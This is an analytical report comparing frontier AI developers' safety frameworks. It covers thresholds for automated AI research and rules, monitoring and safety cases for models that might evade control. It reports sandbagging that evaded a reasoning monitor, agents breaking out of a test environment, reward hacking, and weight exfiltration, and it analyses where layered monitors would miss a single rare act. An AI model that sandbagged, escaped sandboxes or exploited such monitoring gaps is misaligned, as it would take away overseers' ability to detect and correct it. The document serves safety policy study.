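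OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied Astra's release in September, describes five tests:

- *Research debugging* uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It includes six tasks in which the model must notice misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without anyone telling it what to look for.
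- *Kernel optimisation* means writing faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware.
- *Small-scale pretraining* starts from a script that trains a small language model on one chip. The score is the share of training time that the model saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original script.
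- *Post-training* gives the model five hours to improve an open-source model. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means it did at least as well as a reference version that had already been trained to follow instructions.
- *Machine-learning competitions* consist of 72 problems like those on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete.

OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach the High level, and neither do GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the family. In 2025 it concluded the same about o3 and o4-mini, the models in its first system card under version 2. Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI puts this below its indicative threshold for High, but an appendix to the same card describes the result as below the threshold for *Critical*, the next level up. If the main text is right, the threshold for High must be between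 33 and 41 bugs.

That leaves fairly little room for later models to improve before they cross the threshold. OpenAI also rightly points out that a model's success at tuning a small training script does not show that it could design and run the training of a leading model.

The larger problem is that these tests measure separate skills, whereas the High level concerns the effect on a whole research organisation. A model that fixes nearly every bug could still change little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, while a weaker model could have a large effect if every researcher ran ten copies of it. When OpenAI published the card, its agents were already doing more days of work than its researchers.

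There is still a good argument for OpenAI's conclusion, because the agents often needed human help with half-day tasks, which a strong mid-career engineer should manage alone. But this evidence comes from OpenAI's own use of the agents, not from the five tests. A direct test of the High level would measure how much more OpenAI's researchers get done than in 2024, and how much of the difference is due to one model.

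Low scores also prove less if a model can hide its ability. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and evade detection on Monorepo-Bench, a software test the company formerly relied on to assess self-improvement. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught none of the cases. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can underperform undetected, but not that it did so in the real tests. OpenAI concedes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

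### The Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI gives two ways to recognise this, either of which is enough.

The *leading indicator*, meant to appear before progress accelerates, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The *lagging indicator* is the acceleration itself. The model must cause a full generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. This pace must be sustainable for "several months".

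At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, notes that the company had not specified them when it adopted the rule. The halt therefore has no fixed length and could end when OpenAI writes the standard and judges that it has met it.

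OpenAI has since applied the Critical level once, for cybersecurity. After deciding that Astra might reach that level, it paused any work with the model that did not comply with new safeguards, including stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did with tools. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model had reached Critical, and OpenAI announced its release two days later.

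In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". Astra reached that level while the update was apparently still unfinished. OpenAI therefore had to settle Astra's safeguards when it already had the model and was preparing to sell it, which was when delay was most expensive. This doesn't mean the safeguards were poor.

Self-improvement would be harder to handle in the same way. A developer can train a model to refuse to write code for a cyberattack on a bank, but refusals don't help when the danger is research moving too fast for people to follow. The company would have to slow its research, which would mean giving up the benefit it uses the model for.

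### How late the lagging indicator is

Suppose that OpenAI's research suddenly becomes five times as fast as in 2024 and stays there. Suppose also that "several months" means four. The company can declare the level only at the end of that period, by which time it has made

5 × 4 = 20 months

of progress at the 2024 pace. At one generation every four weeks, that is about four generations. OpenAI would have repeated the step from o1 to o3 roughly four times before its own rule required it to stop.

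A twofold test with the same waiting period would allow 2 × 4 = 8 months of progress. The waiting period matters as much as the multiple, as the table shows. Each entry is the progress a developer makes, in months at the 2024 pace, before it can declare the level.

| Pace must last for | Twofold test | Fivefold test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 15 |
| 4 months | 8 | 20 |
| 6 months | 12 | 30 |
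| 12 months | 24 | 60 |

A lower multiple doesn't necessarily give an earlier warning, because a twofold test that requires a year of data allows more progress than a fivefold test that requires four months.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay published online, takes "several months" to mean six and arrives at roughly three years of progress. The same calculation as above gives 30 months, or two and a half years. But the essay acknowledges that its estimate is generous to OpenAI in one respect, because it assumes that the pace jumps straight to five times and then stays constant. Research would more likely speed up gradually and keep speeding up.

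Suppose instead that the pace starts at the 2024 rate and doubles every six months. After *t* months the pace is 2^(*t*/6), and the total progress, in months at the 2024 rate, is about

8.7 × (pace − 1)

The pace has doubled by month 6, so under a twofold test with a four-month wait, the company declares the level in month 10, after about 19 months' worth of progress. Research doesn't reach five times the 2024 pace until month 14, so under a fivefold test the company declares the level in month 18. By then it has made about 60 months' worth of progress, and its research is running at nearly eight times the 2024 pace. The company makes more than three years' worth of progress in the eight months between the two declarations.

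These growth rates are invented, and OpenAI's rules give it several reasons to act sooner. It must start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a level, even before a formal decision, and must add extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A cautious company following these rules would be unlikely to wait until month 18. But the early steps all depend on the company's judgement, and a threshold is most needed when the company is under pressure to be less cautious.

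The leading indicator is supposed to solve this problem by giving advance warning. The essay dismisses it because a model that does research better than the best humans would come too late to be a useful warning. This is a little too harsh, since a superhuman research scientist could exist for some months before anyone had enough chips to make full use of it, and a halt in those months would still help. But research could also accelerate a great deal through large numbers of cheap agents that are merely good. None of them would be a superhuman scientist, so OpenAI would have to rely on the lagging indicator.

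OpenAI does not explain why it chose a factor of five. The reason may lie in its description of the danger, which refers to a pace at which its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to identify and reduce new risks. If five times is that pace, then by the time the test is met, the company will already have been moving too fast for its own oversight for several months. A useful limit would have to be well below the pace at which oversight fails. The High level might have provided that margin, but it triggers only security controls.

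### Anthropic's twofold test

The spring 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year.

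The policy measured this in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in one year would therefore be roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The company would count either an observed or a projected increase, so it could act before the progress happened, although a projection can be wrong.

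If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights with strong security and make a written case that it had identified the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. The higher threshold required still stronger security. OpenAI's High level doesn't require a similar written case, although it describes models fairly similar to those at Anthropic's lower threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold is stricter in that the model must replace a person completely, but looser in that the person is only a beginner.

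Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This makes the test easier to compare with OpenAI's, but it also raises the question of how anyone would know that AI was the cause.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, two concern machine-learning research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI development substantially beyond the historical rate. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost. The company recommends stronger security for the second level than for the first.

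The cost condition makes the second level more realistic, because a model that replaces a research team at fifty times the price won't speed anything up. But prices tend to fall, so a model could reach the level without becoming more capable. The first level contains no number, so Google DeepMind could decide after seeing its own results whether "substantially" means 1.5 times or four times.

Amazon's 2025 framework has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches only if it can replace human researchers and automate the whole development of a leading model. This threshold is close to OpenAI's leading indicator and is weak as an early warning for the same reason. Microsoft's 2025 framework covers AI research under "advanced autonomy", as one of the expert tasks a model might carry out alone. xAI had thresholds for loss of control but none for automated research, and Meta had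 neither.

### Undefined terms

A developer can apply the fivefold test only if it can define a generation. Model names don't reliably show the size of an improvement, since a company can call a small one GPT-7 or a large one GPT-6.1. Scores on a fixed test are better, but a rise from 90% to 95% may be a larger or smaller step than a rise from 40% to 60%. OpenAI has not said which measure it would use. The essay adds that nobody has defined "several months" or "superhuman research-scientist" either.

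This criticism is particularly awkward for OpenAI, whose own second criterion requires tracked capabilities to be measurable. The five tests in the Astra card partly meet that criterion for the High level, but they do much less to meet it for the Critical level, where neither indicator has a published test.

The essay also argues that measurement uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration. It cites an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the upper bound is about three times the lower. On that measure, however, a fivefold change would stand out, though a twofold change might not. The essay is more convincing when it points out that many recent advances came from training models to reason and use tools, for which the measurements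 are even worse.

Critics who want a lower threshold have to accept more false alarms. A limit at twice the old pace gives earlier warning, but ordinary variation could push a company over it. Crossing a limit at five times the old pace is easier to recognise, but the warning may come too late to help. A company could use both limits, with the lower one leading to an outside review and the higher one to a halt, though none of the three developers does exactly this.

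To avoid the problem, the essay proposes using a different measure and having OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. A model with a two-month horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two months. The essay uses this figure because a good researcher without AI might need about that long to write a paper that a leading conference would accept, but it calls the figure somewhat arbitrary.

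This proposal's advantages are that it sets a numerical limit and that an outside body could check it. But the measurement would be slow and expensive, because testers would need many tasks that take people two months each, and people to do them for comparison. A long task isn't necessarily a good test of research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied worked for days and still produced papers that deserved rejection. A model might also exceed the limit without accelerating AI research at all, if chips were limiting progress.

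### Attributing a speed-up to AI

Even with agreed units, a developer must determine how much of any acceleration AI caused. OpenAI's lagging indicator counts a faster generational improvement only if the model is "causing" it, and Anthropic's test has a similar condition. Without such a condition, a company could cross the threshold just by buying more chips.

Analysts compare a company's current pace of progress with its past pace because there is no identical company without AI tools to compare it with over the same months. Between the two periods, the developer has usually bought chips, hired people and learned from its rivals, which can also speed up progress. Its models arrive in batches, so two good releases close together can look like a change of pace.

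Some of these causes can't be separated even in principle. Suppose a laboratory doubles its chips and gives its researchers agents that can run twice as many experiments. Without the agents, many of the chips would sit idle because nobody would have time to plan experiments for them, and without the extra chips, the agents would have to wait for hardware. Since neither would achieve much without the other, the whole gain could be attributed to either one, and a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could attribute it to the chips.

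METR's figures for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold acceleration of which AI caused perhaps 80%, show how much this can matter. One way to read them is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On that reading, Anthropic is below a twofold threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval, where the total is 1.5, and 2.4 at the top, where the total is 2.8. The best outside evidence available is therefore compatible with Anthropic being well below the threshold or clearly above it, so a reasonable person could disagree with Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed one of its thresholds.

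A company could learn more by taking AI tools away from randomly chosen projects for a month. This experiment would measure the tools' effect on individual projects fairly well. It would be less informative about the company as a whole, because projects share code and ideas, and because a team that finishes its programming early may just wait longer for chips. It would also slow some of the company's research, which few companies would accept voluntarily while a competitor was close behind.

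For these reasons, it might be better if a company's first response did not depend on showing that AI caused the speedup. If the pace of progress doubles because of more chips, existing tests still go out of date twice as fast. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next, since a company can restrict its agents if the cause is runaway automation but would test more often if the cause is a surge in chips.

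### Who decides

OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached each level. Its framework allows for outside testing of capabilities if the company judges that a release "warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". According to the critical essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator. OpenAI names no outside evaluator for self-improvement in the Astra card either, though SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, tested the model's knowledge of biology, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking.

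There are practical reasons for this. The debugging test uses OpenAI's unpublished experiments, and the kernel test uses its own hardware. An outsider would need access to commercial secrets and to data about how the company's researchers spend their time. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can arrange such access, although everyone else had to take the most important evidence on trust because of redactions.

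The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right. How OpenAI organises its staff would matter much less if an independent body made the decisions about thresholds.

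OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents these conditions as protections against abuse of the rule, while the critical essay calls the rule an escape hatch.

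The argument for the rule is reasonable for biological weapons, because OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for self-improvement. One company losing control of its research doesn't make it any less dangerous for a second company to do the same, and two companies accelerating at once would leave governments less time to respond. A rewritten framework could sensibly exclude self-improvement from this rule.

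OpenAI's broader defence is that it can't bear the burden of caution alone. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology news site InfoCom, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can still monitor how the models work. Under common standards, a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless one. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

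They would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, so using it avoids arguments about what counts as a generation of models.

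OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The models in OpenAI's own example of a generation, o1 and o3, were built around such reasoning, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss much of the progress that the lagging indicator is meant to catch. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a common measure, but it calculated the figures on its own internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

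## Company rules for models that might evade control

A model can evade its developer's control without speeding up research, so this would not show in figures on the pace of progress. For example, it might do worse on a test than it could, disable an alarm or copy its weights to a rented server. Companies have looser rules for such conduct than for biological weapons or hacking. Few of the rules contain numbers, and the most detailed ones, OpenAI's from late 2026, mainly describe how the company currently works.

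### OpenAI's research categories

When OpenAI split up its 2023 "model autonomy" category in April 2025, only self-improvement became a tracked category with thresholds. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became *research categories*, alongside sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Research categories cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for tracking. OpenAI said its accounts of how autonomy and replication would lead to harm were not yet mature enough.

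| Research category | What the model could do | Response OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in tests and in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
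| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain resources, causing severe harm | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with the models overseeing it, or plant flaws in safety code | Show that the safeguards withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |

For each research category, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could occur, work on better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. OpenAI calls the responses in the table "potential", and no result would oblige it to stop. It also does not promise to test every model for these abilities before release.

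OpenAI's rules on self-copying became looser between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 rules required OpenAI to stop developing a model that could get its own weights past the company's security, unless better safeguards lowered the model's risk grade. Under the 2025 rules, the listed response to the same discovery is to start tracking replication, and OpenAI would still have to write the threshold for it.

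The definition of replication is also narrow. It covers only replication that amounts to severe harm, by the same standard as for the tracked categories, and it excludes models that rely on a tracked capability to replicate. For example, a model that broke into other people's servers to house its copies would be using its hacking skill, so OpenAI would deal with it under cybersecurity.

OpenAI therefore relies heavily on its cybersecurity category to catch models that might evade control. It reasons that a model that can both hack and act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitors, leaving the company unable to track any other risk. The two conditional responses in the table apply from the High level upwards, so they should cover Astra, which OpenAI said in August 2026 might be Critical for cybersecurity. But a model that was good at deceiving its overseers and not especially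 skilled at hacking or biology would trigger neither response.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for this hazard at two levels of *instrumental reasoning*, which is reasoning about what would help to achieve a goal, including how to get around the people in charge. The levels depend on a model's situational awareness, which is its ability to work out and use details of the setting it is running in, and its stealth, which is its ability to circumvent oversight.

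A model reaches level 1 when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model will seriously undermine human control. It reaches level 2 when the company can't rule this out even with an automated system monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Each level marks the point at which an argument for safety no longer holds. Below level 1, the company can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Between levels 1 and 2, it can argue that a monitor would catch the model. Above level 2, it has no agreed argument, and the framework describes the necessary safeguards as a subject of active research. The company calls its whole approach to misalignment exploratory.

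The wording "can't rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes it stricter than it may look. It also makes the result depend on how hard the developer has looked for the ability. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so some measurement is possible, but the levels still set no pass mark that an outsider could apply.

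### Anthropic's risk reports and its former pledge

Anthropic assesses misalignment in risk reports, where it makes a case about the risk from a particular model instead of comparing the model with a fixed threshold. The reports cover ways a model might do serious damage on its own initiative, such as holding back effort on safety research, planting a backdoor in the company's code, tampering with a successor's training data, or moving its own weights out of the company's systems. For each one, Anthropic considers whether the model has shown any inclination to do it, whether it is capable of doing it, and what would stop it. In the first report, a 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible.

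This approach suits the hazard well because it considers capability, propensity and affordance together. Readers can also find the weakest step and challenge it. However, a "very low" rating has no fixed consequence. The same rating could appear in two successive reports even if the second model were several times more dangerous than the first.

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, ended that promise. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

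The argument for the change is that one company pausing alone achieves little. If a careful company stops for six months while three careless ones carry on, the careless ones will then have the most capable models, and the careful company will have less influence over the industry. The argument is serious, but the change removes the pledge in just the circumstances it was meant for. A company far ahead of its rivals can easily pause even without a pledge, while one in a close race is under the most pressure to skip precautions. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

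Even without the pledge, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks in 2026, according to InfoCom, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But nobody outside the company could have known in advance that it would pause, or could have objected if it hadn't.

### xAI's honesty score

xAI's August 2025 framework has what the other companies lack, a number. To accept the risk of losing control of a model, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published that year.

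MASK separates lying from being wrong. The testers first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then ask again in a setting that gives it a reason to answer differently, such as playing a press officer for a company with a faulty product. The second answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the first, so evasions and honest mistakes are excluded.

Using this as a proxy has some merit. Developers rely on models' statements, so a model that readily misreports its beliefs is harder to supervise. The benchmark is also public, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

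MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model that lies for the press office because someone told it to may still be perfectly controllable, and an honest model could openly refuse to be shut down. A model hiding a plan of its own would have every reason to answer MASK's questions truthfully. The test also involves no tools, long tasks or opportunities to copy anything, so its results are weak evidence of what an agent would do in a company's network.

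The limit is also lenient. xAI allowed a model to lie almost half the time under pressure, while the same framework required it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about weapons. Grok 4 passed with a dishonesty rate of 43%, according to its 2025 model card. A limit of 5% would make the score a reasonable minimum standard for honesty, though the score still wouldn't measure loss of control. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

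Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but had no measure of loss of control. It would have applied to a Meta model that began to evade oversight only if the evasion also helped cause one of the listed catastrophes.

### The safeguards companies rely on

The companies differ more in their thresholds than in their safeguards. OpenAI has published the most detail, largely because it had to explain what it would change after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

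**Alignment training** tries to remove a model's inclination to evade control. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards good results. If the grader gives full marks to a program that only appears to work, training reinforces cheating. In guidelines published in September, OpenAI therefore calls for agents and people to clean up the training tasks, and for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

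The same guidelines keep graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. The people monitoring it would then lose their best evidence of an intention to cheat.

**Sandboxing** limits what a model can reach. After the July incident, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designed the new network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. OpenAI also gives only vetted defenders access to the strongest hacking abilities.

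**Monitoring** is meant to catch misconduct that the other measures failed to prevent. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest training runs, and left some training and test runs with tools unmonitored. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use.

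OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system with four levels, numbered from 0, each slower and more thorough than the one before. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the first three:

- At level 0, small classifiers called activation probes look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. They let through whatever seems harmless, except for a random 5%, which goes on for review anyway.
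- At level 1, another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- At level 2, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read related transcripts and run code in an isolated environment.

Level 3 is another automated investigation, and people handle whatever remains after it. For the largest training runs and the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use, the process starts at level 1, without the probes.

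The random 5% is a good defence against habits and a poor one against single events. If the probes overlook a certain kind of misconduct, and it happens *n* times, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for one case, 51% for 14 and 90% for 45. A model that quietly falsifies test results every day would probably come to light. A model that copies its weights once probably wouldn't, unless something else caught it.

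Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central switch that OpenAI added in November. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with a service called Control Room before producing any output. Staff or a monitor can stop a job by canceling its number, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The switch doesn't depend on researchers' own code, which matters because they write many programs and change them constantly. OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms that the models also stop if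 the service fails.

The switch takes 35 seconds, but it is only the last step in stopping a model. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, the switch accounts for about 1% of the total time. In September, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. Automatic stops remove most of that delay in clear cases, and OpenAI now uses them when a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

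### OpenAI's scheme of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI put these measures together in one scheme. It has four layers of protection, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists as follows:

1. alignment, so that the model behaves as its developers intend;
2. security and sandboxing, which restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach;
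3. blocking safeguards, which judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones;
4. monitoring and response, which find unusual behaviour and allow people to intervene.

If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on which of three stages the model has reached.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protection |
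|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet in frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

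In the research stage, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone, so it trains frontier models behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the training job from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the cluster cuts it off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers so that people can fix the gaps the models find.

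OpenAI gives three reasons for being strictest when no customer is involved. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them at a scale that no customer would, as when 10,000 agents worked together on a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. Training also involves a vast number of actions that no person reviews individually.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI recognises the move to internal deployment as a sharp change. A model that had no internet access can now read the company's messages and change its source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction, and others replay records of real coding work to see what the new model would have done. Once the model is in use, a program called Auto-Review refers risky-looking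 actions back to the employee, and monitors watch especially for data leaving the company.

Before external deployment, the company runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations test the most capable models. After release, agents and staff look for customers misusing the model and for cases where the model itself misbehaved. They can compare several accounts, which a classifier checking one request at a time can't do.

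OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises. If a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if no one was harmed, and discloses the failure where it can. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

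The scheme fills several of the gaps in OpenAI's 2025 framework. It applies to every frontier model, whatever its score in biology or hacking, and it treats a model in training as a danger in its own right. OpenAI's stated practice for models in training is stricter than the EU Code, which allows lighter testing until a model goes on sale.

How much protection the four layers provide together depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer misses one dangerous attempt in ten and the failures are independent, all four miss the same attempt once in 10,000 attempts. But if one attempt in 100 exploits a weakness that all four layers share, the overall miss rate is at least one in 100, a hundred times higher, however good each layer is otherwise. Shared weaknesses are likely because several of the layers are AI models from the same company, which may well misclassify the same dangerous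 actions as harmless.

OpenAI also conducts the review before each stage itself, and it has not published a pass mark. For example, nothing in the scheme determines whether a model that got around restrictions in two of 500 tests could start work on the company's source code.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's answer to that problem is the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not lead to unauthorised access to other systems", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk,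 and applies safety cases to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

A safety case requires the developer to show safety before work proceeds, whereas an ordinary threshold allows work to continue until a test shows danger. A vague or missing test therefore lets the developer continue under a threshold but delays the work under a safety case.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance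 reviews. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run could not continue.

The vetoes are probably the most useful part, although everyone who holds one would still work for the company that wants the model. They let several people stop work, and Carlucci and colleagues found no role with that power in the published rules.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. By November, though, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Many are presumably short or shared between jobs, since a laboratory runs far more experiments than anyone could examine in depth. A safety case may therefore be anything from a few paragraphs to a book.

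Outside assessors could help to distinguish these. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

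Apollo's assignment resembles a small safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that a team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

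OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic, which had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors receive what OpenAI thinks each assessment needs. That may be enough to test a claim OpenAI has made, but it is less likely to reveal a problem nobody there has thought of.

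### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists five claims a developer can make to argue that a model won't cause harm through misalignment. One is that the model can't act alone. The other four apply to a model that can: its values are aligned, it follows instructions, people and AI systems oversee it, or the design of the system it runs in leaves it no means of causing harm.

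Developers have preferred to argue that their models are safe because they lack the ability to evade control. If a model can't find the weights, get past the access controls or run a server, its developer doesn't have to establish whether it would try to. The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails, which is fairly easy to collect. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. In August 2026 it said that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it could no longer rely on that argument, at least for breaking into computer systems.

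The argument from inability is weakening because models are becoming more capable and because a failed test is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. OpenAI already treats any measurement of ability as a lower bound. Once a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, a low score supports a claim of inability only if the developer can also show that the model was trying. The developer then has to make a claim about the model's propensity, which the argument from inability was supposed to make unnecessary.

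The argument still works for parts of a problem. A developer might show that a model can break out of a sandbox but can't earn enough money to keep a copy running for a month. The argument also works for small models, which is one reason to use them as monitors when they are good enough at the task.

Anthropic anticipated the change in 2024, when it published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model. The model's developers couldn't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, sandbag their tests or undermine their monitoring. Since the developers couldn't show that the model lacked these abilities, Anthropic tried three other kinds of evidence: the model's internal workings, controls that would hold even if it were hostile, and an analysis of what its training had rewarded. Nobody yet knew how to complete these safety cases.

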